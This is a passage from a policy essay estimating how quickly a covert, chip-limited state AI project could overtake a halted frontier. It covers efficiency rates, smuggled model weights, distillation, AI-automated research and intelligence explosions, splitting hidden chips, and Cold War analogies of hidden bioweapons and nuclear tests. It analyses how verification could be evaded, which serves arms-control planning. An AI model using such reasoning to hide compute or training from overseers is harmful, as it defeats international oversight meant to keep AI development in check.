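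This is compatible with the importance of scale, because Barnett counts innovations while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one helped. The transformer was among the innovations that took little computing power to develop. Its inventors used eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100, and a single H100 could repeat all the experiments in their paper in a little over a day. So at least one method that helps enormously at large scale came from very small experiments. Finding the Chinchilla correction, however, took a series of large training runs.

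Barnett lists several reasons why the estimates are too low. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on, and work inside companies that publish little. They also leave out most of the later work needed to show that an idea still helps in a large model, and many ideas don't. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A project that could run only small tests might also discard a method that shows modest benefits in those tests but would be extremely valuable in a large run.

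The computation used to develop a typical innovation in Barnett's sample also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that growth continued until 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP.

That would be far too much computing power for a group hiding 16 chips, but not for a state. At the efficiency assumed earlier for the hidden training run, 10,000 H100e could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. This would be enough to develop more than a hundred innovations, given the computing power each is projected to need in 2028. If failures raised that requirement tenfold, it would still be enough for about a dozen, as long as the project did nothing else with its chips.

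A small stock of chips would be a serious handicap when testing those ideas at full scale. A training run as large as Grok 4's would occupy 10,000 H100e for four years. Researchers can usually learn a good deal from smaller runs, and one a hundredth of that size would take only two weeks, but the project would then have to guess how the method would behave at a hundred times the scale. A project with 500,000 H100e could do the full run in a month, so it could test its best ideas at full scale, though not many each year.

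Barnett also notes that researchers would adapt to a shortage of chips by stopping unpromising experiments earlier and looking for ideas that needed less testing. Most AI research has been done by people whose supply of chips was growing quickly, so it may be a poor guide to what a capable team could do if it had to use chips sparingly.

### Closing a hundredfold handicap

These rates can replace the invented one in the earlier example of a covert project with a hundredth of the leading developers' compute. If everyone else stands still, the project reaches the old frontier once its methods are 100 times as efficient. With methods improving *m*-fold a year, this takes

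log 100 ÷ log *m* years.

The last column shows the wait if secrecy and a shortage of chips hold the project to a third of each rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. This makes the wait three times as long.

| Improvement in methods per year | Where the rate comes from | Years at full speed | Years at a third of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, data and model size held fixed | 9.8 | 29.4 |
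| 3-fold | The 2024 study, pretraining only | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, Scher's forecast for catch-up | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, upper result for catch-up | 1.1 | 3.4 |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a secret project working at full speed needs more than four years to catch up, and one working at a third of that speed needs well over a decade. If they improve twentyfold a year, the slower project catches up in less than five years. This difference could change a negotiator's mind about whether a halt is safe.

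A third of the speed may be too high an estimate for the project. The measured rates come from the combined work of many companies and universities, which learn from one another and use one another's models. A covert project would have only its own discoveries and whatever it could take from others. A project with 500,000 H100e would have almost as many chips as xAI had at the end of 2025, but xAI didn't produce the field's progress by itself.

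A catch-up rate also applies only until the project reaches the old frontier. If the project gets there at a third of Scher's twentyfold rate, learning from existing models and papers, that takes 4.6 years. It then has to find new methods itself. If it does so at a third of the threefold rate, getting ten times ahead takes another 6.3 years, for a total of about 11. Using a third of the twentyfold rate throughout would have given a total of seven years. If frontier progress with fixed compute is closer to 1.6-fold a year than threefold, the total rises to about 19 years.

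The first stage, catching up with existing models, is much easier to predict than the second because developers have done it many times. A project with a copy of a pre-deal model could largely skip the first stage.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by measuring how fast efficiency improves in frontier models and how that rate responds to research effort, as Tadepalli recommends. In Tadepalli's model of whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

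Researchers could repeat the comparison of old and new methods with much larger training runs to test whether the gains from the transformer keep growing as Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Epoch AI also wants measurements of progress in post-training, where public data on compute are scarce, and of how a shortage of chips affects research. Companies could release records of failed experiments, which would show how much Barnett's figures leave out.

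Chinese developers have few chips to do research with because of American export controls, but they can read foreign papers and learn from foreign models. Their record is therefore mostly evidence about catching up.

In a closer test, a good research team would get a fixed stock of chips and a frontier model, but no access to new papers or any better model. After a year or two, independent testers could measure how much more capable the team's models had become and how much extra compute the original methods would have needed to match them. This would resemble the supervised "shadow" project discussed earlier, but a company could run it now, while the frontier is still moving and the team's results would be unlikely to exceed what others already had. Even a rough answer would help, because the time a secret project needs depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If the test showed a 1.5-fold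 improvement a year, a project moving at a third of that speed would take about 17 years to gain a tenfold lead over a frozen frontier. If it showed a sixfold improvement, the project would take less than four.

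## What a covert project could carry over from before the deal

Those waiting times are mostly based on the assumption that a project has to get back to the old frontier on its own. But a state that signs a deal already has, or can get, much of what it would need: the weights of existing models, the code and data for training them, people who have trained such models, and published methods. Some of these would be as useful in twenty years as on the day of signing, while others would lose their value much sooner.

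### What keeps and what goes stale

Of everything a project could carry over, model weights would last best. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The copy will run as well after twenty years as on the first day, if the project still has working chips, and no government can prove that it has deleted its last copy. MIRI's draft leaves pre-deal models in use, so a project could keep its copy openly and would only have to hide any further training beyond the permitted 10^23 FLOP, a limit that 10,000 hidden H100e would reach in about seven hours.

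Training code and data are files too, but downloadable models don't usually come with them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which people can download and run, from open-source ones, which also come with the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of 16 notable open releases includes the full data recipe. With weights alone, a project can run a model and train it further, but it can't retrain the model from scratch to test a new design. To do that, it would have to get the recipe from a company or start from one of the less capable models whose makers publish everything.

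The recipe also becomes less useful over time. A model learns nothing more from a training task once it solves it every time, so a project needs harder tasks as its models improve. Code written for one kind of chip may need rewriting for another.

Skilled people are the hardest asset to preserve. They retire, forget details and take other jobs, and nobody can copy them. In a long halt, the project would also find few replacements, because nobody outside it would have trained a frontier model for years. Its own staff could stay in practice, but only at the scale its hidden chips allowed.

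A covert project could keep using published methods indefinitely, but lawful developers know them too, so they give the project a starting point but no lead. Methods that companies never published may be more valuable, but a state could get them only through those companies' code or staff.

An American covert project could take all this from the world's leading companies. A Chinese one could take it from Chinese companies, but would have to steal whatever American companies kept private. Either could use the models that are free to download, so any cheat could start with at least those.

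### How close free models are to the frontier

The best free, open-weight models are only months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

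Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its own capability index since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, finds that the best open-weight model matched the cybersecurity scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private results are probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not.

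Companies also have unreleased models that are better than their public ones, so the gap to the real frontier is wider than any of these figures.

Even so, this handicap is small compared with the hundredfold shortage of compute in the earlier examples. If effective compute at the frontier has been growing fifteenfold a year, a project three months behind has about half the frontier's effective compute, and one ten months behind has about a tenth. Under a freeze, the lag stops growing. A covert project whose effective compute grew tenfold in a decade would then need about one year to make up each month of lag, or three years in total if Raschka's figure is right and ten if the private benchmarks are a better guide.

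### Learning from a stronger model

A project could catch up sooner through distillation, by collecting a stronger model's answers to a large set of questions and tasks and training its own model to give similar ones. The answers show how the stronger model breaks a problem into steps and when it checks its work. The stronger model's developer had to discover how to train those habits, often through long and expensive trial and error, but the project can instill them by training on the answers.

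Distillation stops helping when the weaker model nears the stronger one's level, because training corrects the weaker model only where their answers differ, and they differ less as it improves. The weaker model also learns the stronger one's mistakes.

A project could partly get round this by having its best model attempt a problem hundreds of times, keeping only the answers that pass a test, and training on those. The resulting model can be better than the one that produced the answers. But the attempts take up chip time, and the method needs a reliable test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that training by trial and error has worked well in coding and mathematics, where computers can check solutions, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction.

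The record of open-weight developers fits this account. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. But since the best closed models have kept improving, open-weight developers' failure to overtake them is weak evidence about what those developers would do if that improvement stopped.

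Distillation would be more useful after some deals than others. Under a halt, lawful models don't improve, so a covert project could distill them to catch up, but only once. Under Plan A, it could pose as an ordinary customer of each new lawful model and stay a short distance behind the declared frontier. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to help companies resist distillation by foreign rivals and to set security standards against the theft of weights. Both measures would help more before a deal than after, since nobody can take back a leaked model.

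### Can pre-deal models do the research?

A project needs new ideas to get past the old frontier, and until recently those had to come from people. When MIRI made its case in November 2025, a member of its team wrote that, as far as they knew, AIs weren't yet good enough to drive research progress. That has begun to change over the past year.

Much of the evidence comes from the evaluator METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a given reliability, such as half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the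 horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested. Optimisation, such as making a program run faster on the same machine, is a large part of what a project short of chips would need.

These tasks are tidier than real research. METR says they are self-contained and well specified, and that the humans attempting them start with no background, like a newly hired contractor. Models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR had them design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they could "not yet" automate the organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

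Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates of the length of tasks that AI models can complete with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task length is 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times what Google sees. At METR's doubling rate, a 33-fold difference is only about a year and a half of progress, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

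On the other side, IFP cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. The experiment covered one problem, but sceptics expect AI to do this kind of work badly.

### What happened at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research. It found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI. METR had unusual access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the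 evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. According to IFP, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no speed-up as of August. That may be consistent with METR's finding, because Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

Human research must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough derivation:

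1. Better methods are only one source of progress, and the other, training compute, hasn't accelerated. For overall progress to double, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of improvement depends on the square root of each, so labour has to increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
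3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To keep up the pace, labour has to increase further, to maybe ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much a pre-deal model would speed up a covert project. Suppose a project with only human researchers would need ten years to make its methods ten times as efficient. If it had a model that multiplied their labour by ten, and running the model took no chips away from experiments, it would go √10, or about 3.2, times as fast and need a little over three years. If running the model took half of its chips away from experiments, it would go √(10 × 0.5), or about 2.2, times as fast and need about four and a half years.

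A covert project might not get a tenfold boost from the same model, though, because it would have far fewer chips than Anthropic to run the model on. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run their own AIs as outsiders do. A covert project would be somewhere between the two.

A shortage of chips also slows a project more if it depends on AI labour. A team of human researchers stays the same size when it loses chips, so with a fortieth of a company's compute it would find new methods about six times (√40) more slowly. A team of AIs shrinks along with its chips, so it would have a fortieth of both the labour and the experiments, and would go 40 times more slowly than a company running the same AIs. Automated research therefore helps a covert project compete if companies at the frontier have halted, but leaves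 it further behind if they are still advancing.

### Acceleration on a fixed stock of chips

So far the pre-deal model gives the project a one-time boost. But if the model can do all of the research, it can also improve itself, which might set off the software-driven intelligence explosion discussed earlier. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, a developer could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Better software provides more and better AI researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, so whether progress then accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

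A simple model makes the condition clearer. Let *S* be the efficiency of the software and *R* the amount of research effort:

growth rate of *S* = *R*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*)

Here *λ* is how much extra research effort helps and *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. When software improves at a steady rate, the two effects balance, so *λ* times the growth rate of effort equals *β* times the growth rate of software. Forethought estimates that software efficiency for language models doubles about every six months and that this is probably faster than research effort has grown. If so, *λ* is larger than *β*. Once AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort *R* rises in proportion to the software level *S*. The growth rate of software is then proportional to *S*^(*λ* − *β*), so it increases as the software improves.

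That condition doesn't depend on the number of chips. A project with a fortieth of the chips would start more slowly, by a factor of 40^*λ*, but its progress would still accelerate. If the model is right, having only a small hidden stock of chips would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

Forethought considers two bottlenecks that could keep progress from accelerating. One is compute for experiments. If experiments matter as much as labour and the project can't run more of them, effort rises only with the square root of *S*, and progress accelerates only if *λ* is more than twice *β*. Forethought replies that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them. That helps if small experiments are informative, but much less if researchers have to test their ideas at full scale.

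The other bottleneck is training time. A run can take months, and faster researchers still have to wait for it to finish. Forethought expects better algorithms to shorten this wait too. A method that is ten times as efficient could cut a 90-day run to nine days, if the developer only wants the same capability.

According to Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, progress at Anthropic doubled when research labour grew faster but compute didn't. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But compute could still become a limit later, and researchers might discover some algorithms only at larger scales of training. Davidson concludes that acceleration "could go either way", and that even without it, full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast.

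A covert project might reach the "later" stage immediately, because it would start with many AI researchers and few chips for their experiments. Anthropic had a large and growing supply of chips when it got its speed-up.

### Dividing the hidden chips

A project has to choose how many of its chips run AI researchers, how many run experiments and how many train new models. Take the 500,000 H100e in Plan A's covert-project branch, and assume that:

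- research speed is proportional to the square root of AI labour times experiment compute, as in Cotra's formula;
- AI labour is proportional to the number of chips that run it;
- the project wants to do a training run as large as Grok 4's, which would take the whole stock 29 days.

| AI researchers | Experiments | Training | Research speed | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | No run |
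| 45% | 45% | 10% | 90% | 290 days |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 87 days |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 57% | 290 days |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% | 36 days |

The project in the top row does research fastest but never trains a model that uses what it finds. If it split its compute evenly three ways, it could complete about four large training runs a year, with research going at two-thirds of that top speed. With 10,000 H100e, the bottom of MIRI's range, each run would take 12 years under the same split, so the project would have to rely on improving the model it inherited.

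Most projects would have enough chips to run many copies of an AI researcher. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would produce 500 tokens a second. If a person thinking and typing produces the equivalent of ten tokens a second, one chip could do the work of 50 people. A third of 500,000 H100e could then run about eight million AI researchers, and a third of 10,000 could run about 170,000, compared with the 5,000 or so technical researchers at the top AI companies.

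These numbers are crude, and a long task can require much more computation per token, but they suggest that extra copies would soon add very little. The AI Futures Project's modellers think that a hundred times as many coders would only double research effort, while ten times as much experiment compute would multiply it by 2.5. If both estimates hold for AI researchers, a project should use about a quarter of its non-training chips to run AIs and three-quarters for experiments. The quality of the inherited model would then matter much more than the number of copies, because a model with better judgement wastes fewer experiments.

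### Why the starting date matters

The later a deal is made, the better the model a covert project would inherit. At METR's doubling rate, a one-year delay would make the model's time horizon ten times as long, so it could do almost seven weeks of a person's work on checkable tasks instead of 27 hours. This supports the view in Plan A that covert projects are far more worrying once AI has automated coding.

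Weights can also replace staff once AI can do research. A project would then depend mostly on a file that doesn't deteriorate, rather than on skilled people, who are scarce, age and can be watched. It could also manage with far fewer employees, so fewer people could leak the secret or arouse suspicion by disappearing from public life. Tracking the top 500 researchers, as MIRI suggests, would lose most of its value.

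A late deal would also have to address models that are already public. If some of the models that MIRI's draft leaves in use could do AI research by themselves, every user would lawfully have an automated researcher, and inspectors would have to police what people did with it. Governments could try to withdraw the most capable closed models, but they couldn't recall weights that people had downloaded. If open-weight models stay three to ten months behind the best closed ones, governments have roughly that long to act after a company first automates its research.

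Plan A may leave little margin, since its deal begins only a year before AI would otherwise automate coding in the scenario. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. It also cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. If the company leaders are right, a deal in 2029 would start after AI had automated coding. Company leaders have reasons to sound confident, and Naam's data suggest that real research is harder to automate than benchmarks imply, but negotiators can't assume they have until 2029.

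### An experiment that would measure AI research on few chips

None of the existing evidence shows how much research AI can do with little compute. METR's tests measure what models can do on set tasks, and its study of Anthropic measures what models add at a company with plenty of chips. A useful experiment would vary both the model and the number of chips.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's pilot of part of the method. METR gave participants eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and randomly assigned each of them one of two AI models. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone did the same task, the difference reflects the models and not a change in the kind of work people chose to do.

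The test proposed in the previous section, in which an isolated team gets a frontier model and a fixed stock of chips, could use the same approach. A company or a government institute would set up several such teams and randomly assign each one no AI model, last year's model or the newest, along with a stock of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 H100e. Each team would have to do everything with its own stock, including running the AI, so it would face the same choices as a covert project. After six months or a year, independent testers would measure each team's progress as in the single-team test.

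Under Cotra's formula, cutting the chips a hundredfold should slow the human-only teams about tenfold and the teams that rely almost entirely on AI about a hundredfold. If the AI teams slowed by much less, inherited weights would be more dangerous than the formula implies, and even the bottom of MIRI's range would be a serious worry. If the AI teams hardly improved on their starting model at 10,000 H100e, negotiators could worry less about small hidden stocks and focus on finding large ones. The experiment would have to be repeated with each new generation of models, because results from this year's models would be weak evidence of what a project could do with the models it might inherit in 2029.

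## What past secret weapons programs gained while rivals held back

Nobody has yet run experiments like these, so the nearest evidence comes from states that secretly kept working on a weapon after a rival had given it up. Few cases qualify, because the rival must really have stopped or slowed. Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles don't count, since the victors remained free to arm. The Soviet biological weapons program after 1972 fits well. The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 fits only partly, because the Soviet Union's known secret work was mostly preparation.

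### A huge program against a rival that had stopped

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons program in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. The Biological Weapons Convention, which both superpowers signed in April 1972, bans developing, making and keeping such weapons. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft also included on-site verification and a ban on research, and that the Americans and Soviets deleted both. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own program a few months before signing.

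Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the Soviet biological weapons program, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were kept ready for wartime, and they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. A review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* puts the program's scientists, engineers and support staff at 65,000.

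The known results were modest for an effort of that size. By 1990 the program had proof-tested 13 agents and delivery systems, but its stockpile still held only genetically unmodified bacteria and viruses. Its weapons were sprayers for medium bombers and air-dropped munitions that scattered small bomblets. Neither could reach the continental United States outside Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design.

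The Soviet Union got well ahead in research. It was the only country known to have used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. But after 18 years, little of that research had reached the stockpile, so its lead in usable weapons was mainly that it had some and America had none.

The record may understate what the Soviet biological weapons program achieved. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the standard history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, Carus (2014) points out that the book describes only two weapons. Carus finds it hard to believe that so large a program had such limited capabilities. Russia still keeps the relevant archives closed.

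Progress was slow partly because of secrecy and partly because Soviet biology was already weak. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and that in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists didn't understand molecular biology. The program's leading scientific advocate, Yuri Ovchinnikov, reportedly said that the party would pay for a weapon but not for ten medicines. Several former weapons scientists thought he had little personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and money for biology. A covert AI project would probably start much closer to the frontier, and the people running it would probably care more about the result.

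The Soviet program also depended heavily on other people's work. According to Leitenberg, nearly all its lines of research after 1972 followed ones already visible in the American program before 1969. The new genetic techniques came from Western civilian science, which had never stopped. In that respect, the program was more like a covert project that could read everyone's papers under Plan A than one operating under a halt on AI research. It is therefore weak evidence about how fast a secret project would advance without outside research to copy.

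AI methods are also much easier to copy than biological weapons. The Soviets could learn a technique from a published paper, but they then had to grow organisms in bulk, keep them stable and build something to deliver them. A covert AI project that copied a method could use it as soon as it had trained a model, and one that copied the model itself could use it the same day. The Soviets added little to their stockpile in 18 years, but that would be a poor guide to how quickly an AI project could turn research into something useful.

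### How the program stayed hidden, and what that cost

The Soviet biological weapons program violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the day the treaty took effect in March 1975. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over parts of the city and six villages. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists quotes historians who described American intelligence on the program as only "a little less meager" in the 1980s than in the 1970s. The breakthrough came in 1989, more than 14 years after the violation began, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major laboratory, defected to Britain.

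The Soviet biological weapons program continued after it was exposed. Leitenberg reports that American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close it on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed and promised to abolish it, but after further defections the United States and Britain said it was still running that September.

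The Soviet record is discouraging for anyone who expects a secret project with many employees to leak quickly, or to stop once it does. A covert AI project might need only a small fraction of the Soviet program's staff. But the convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet program only had to hide from intelligence services that had no right to look inside its buildings. Both MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A would give inspectors that right.

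Secrecy did hurt the program, though it may have limited its military usefulness more than it slowed research. Zilinskas describes a two-volume study, based largely on interviews with senior Soviet planners and analysts, in which the words "biology" and "biological" never appear. He attributes this mainly to extreme compartmentalisation, meaning that even most of the General Staff probably knew nothing about the program. Officers who don't know about a weapon can't plan to use it, and it can't deter an enemy unless the enemy knows it exists. Secrecy would limit the usefulness of an AI less, because a few people could use it for research or planning without telling the rest of the government.

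The publisher of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012) writes that the research "added nothing to the country's security". That seems right for the years of peace in which the program operated. Former weapons scientists told the historians that the targets might have been China, NATO bases or the survivors of a nuclear war. None of those wars happened, so nobody knows how useful the weapons would have been. The United States also kept its nuclear arsenal throughout, so a Soviet lead in biological weapons could hardly have overturned the balance of power.

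The Soviets may have believed that they were only keeping up. The KGB told weapons scientists that America was still doing offensive work. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Until 1971, American agencies had also used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret program. How much this influenced Soviet leaders is unknown, but the episode supports Wagman's point that a government struggles to sustain restraint when it isn't confident that its rival is restrained too.

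### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause was voluntary and nobody inspected it, so American officials soon worried that the Soviets were testing underground.

A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky examined the question for President Kennedy in July 1961. The panel began its findings, in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, by admitting that it didn't know whether the Soviets had tested in secret. Some activity looked suspicious, but innocent explanations fit it equally well.

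The panel then judged that America would keep some technological superiority for a while if neither side tested. But if the Soviets alone tested, secretly and underground, they could take the lead after as little as three to four years of extensive testing. The panel still saw time to respond, and thought that none of the American tests under discussion was urgent enough to make a reasonable delay critical.

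During the pause, both sides ran experiments that came close to being weapons tests. The United States carried out 46 "hydronuclear" experiments, which released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, each equivalent to less than a hundredth of a pound of explosive. They were meant to solve safety problems in weapons already in production, and President Eisenhower ruled that they weren't weapons tests. Soviet physicists ran similar experiments to study plutonium and uranium under extreme pressure. Parties to an AI deal would have the same trouble deciding which small experiments count as forbidden research.

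On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union openly resumed nuclear testing and set off more than 40 explosions in about two months. American intelligence concluded that work at the test sites had been under way for many months and that Moscow had probably made the final decision in late July, according to the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). Kennedy authorised underground tests within days, but American atmospheric tests couldn't begin until the following April. Secret preparation therefore gave the Soviets a head start of almost eight months in atmospheric testing, the kind that mattered most for large weapons.

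Early accounts of what they gained differed. In October, the Associated Press reported in *Russian A-Tests* that American scientists had found no sign of a major advance, though they had analysed only about half of the explosions detected by then. Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* describes a later National Security Council meeting at which a fuller intelligence estimate "made for unhappy reading".

In January 1962, a group under the physicist Hans Bethe made the most detailed assessment, which survives in censored form as the State Department's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group*. It found Soviet technology highly sophisticated. But of the twelve tests between 1.5 and 5 megatons, three appeared to be proof tests of devices from 1958, and a fourth was of a device very similar to one from that year. At least two more were "modest but significant improvements" on 1958 designs. The Soviets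 would need further tests to match America's lightest warheads. They carried out 66 more in the second half of 1962, according to the State Department's *Addendum to December 20 Report of NSAM 205 Committee*.

In a televised address in March 1962 (the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962), Kennedy said that the Soviet tests had not by themselves given Moscow nuclear superiority. He added that they had produced enough data for two or three years of analysis, and that another series might be dangerous if the West made no further progress. His concession is more believable because he had reason to stress Soviet gains, since he was explaining why America would test in the atmosphere again.

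None of these assessments attributes any Soviet gain to secret tests. Soviet designers could prepare in secret, but to learn whether their designs worked, they had to set off large explosions that other countries could detect. A covert AI project could train and test a model in the same building, so testing wouldn't expose it. It could therefore probably achieve more in secret than the Soviets did during the moratorium.

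It is a better guide to what happens when a government prepares in secret and then openly breaks a deal, which is close to Davidson's worry about lawful data centres. America could tolerate being eight months behind because it already had a large arsenal and nuclear weapons improved over years. If an intelligence explosion took only weeks, the same delay could be disastrous.

Kennedy also rejected another uninspected pause with American laboratories on standby. He said top scientists wouldn't keep concentrating on an experiment that might never happen, and that the administration had found the plan "impossible of execution". A long halt on AI would create the same problem. Researchers who obeyed it would move to other work while a covert team stayed in practice, so the law-abiding side might take months to restart even after discovering the cheating.

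Neither case gave the Soviet Union a decisive lead, but two cases are too few to estimate how often cheating works. Even if cheats gained such a lead 78 percent of the time, two independent attempts would both fail about one time in twenty. These two weren't independent, since they involved the same cheat and the same rival. The record also leaves out any secret program that was never discovered.

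### What a cheat could gain at each size of explosion

Nuclear experts work out how large a test a state could hide and what it could learn from a test of that size, which is more useful than counting cases. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) applies this method to the 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear explosions.

The study first looks at detection from the cheat's side. Monitors usually quote the smallest explosion they would detect 90 percent of the time, but a cheat who wants a 90 percent chance of escaping has to stay well below that. For explosions in hard rock where seismic waves travel well, the study relates magnitude *m* to yield *Y*, in kilotons, by

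*m* = 4.45 + log *Y*

In 2007, the main international seismic network had a 90 percent chance of detecting a magnitude 3.4 explosion, or about 90 tons of TNT, across Asia, Europe and North Africa. At magnitude 3.0, or 35 tons, the chance was 10 percent. A country that wanted to keep its risk of detection that low would therefore have to test at less than half the 90-ton threshold.

A cheat could hide a larger explosion by muffling it in a large underground cavity. In the best documented case, in salt, a 380-ton explosion looked like one of about 5 tons. The National Research Council assumes that a cavity in hard rock would make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, though nobody has tried this with a nuclear device. At Russia's closely watched Arctic test site, a cheat using such a cavity could hide at most about 200 tons. With regional monitoring across Asia, Europe, North Africa and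 North America, the most a cheat could hide is below a kiloton.

The risk of detection also grows with each test, and nuclear states have usually needed several tests to trust a new weapon. A state with a 90 percent chance of hiding each test has an 81 percent chance of hiding two, 73 percent of hiding three, and 35 percent of hiding ten.

The study then sets out the possible gains. This is a simplified version for a state with long testing experience:

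| Yield | Chance of hiding it | What the state could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ton | Likely to stay hidden | Safety checks and answers to some questions about existing weapons |
| 1 to 100 tons | May stay hidden, depending on the place | Some simple weapons of very low yield |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Likely to be detected without muffling, less so with it | Proof tests of compact weapons of up to a kiloton |
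| 1 to 10 kilotons | Unlikely to stay hidden | Some low-yield thermonuclear weapons |
| Over 10 kilotons | Can't be hidden | New thermonuclear designs and advanced strategic weapons |

The nuclear tests that would matter most are also the hardest to hide. The National Research Council concludes that Russia and China probably couldn't deploy new kinds of strategic weapon, beyond those their past tests support, without several multi-kiloton tests, which monitors would likely detect. Smaller tests might help them modernise, but the study found no gain from hidden testing that would require the United States to resume its own. Whether the United States would have to resume testing is one way to judge if a violation is militarily significant, the usual standard in arms control. The finding also counters the argument of test-ban opponents, described by Daley, that any possibility of cheating was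 reason enough to reject a ban.

### A similar table for AI

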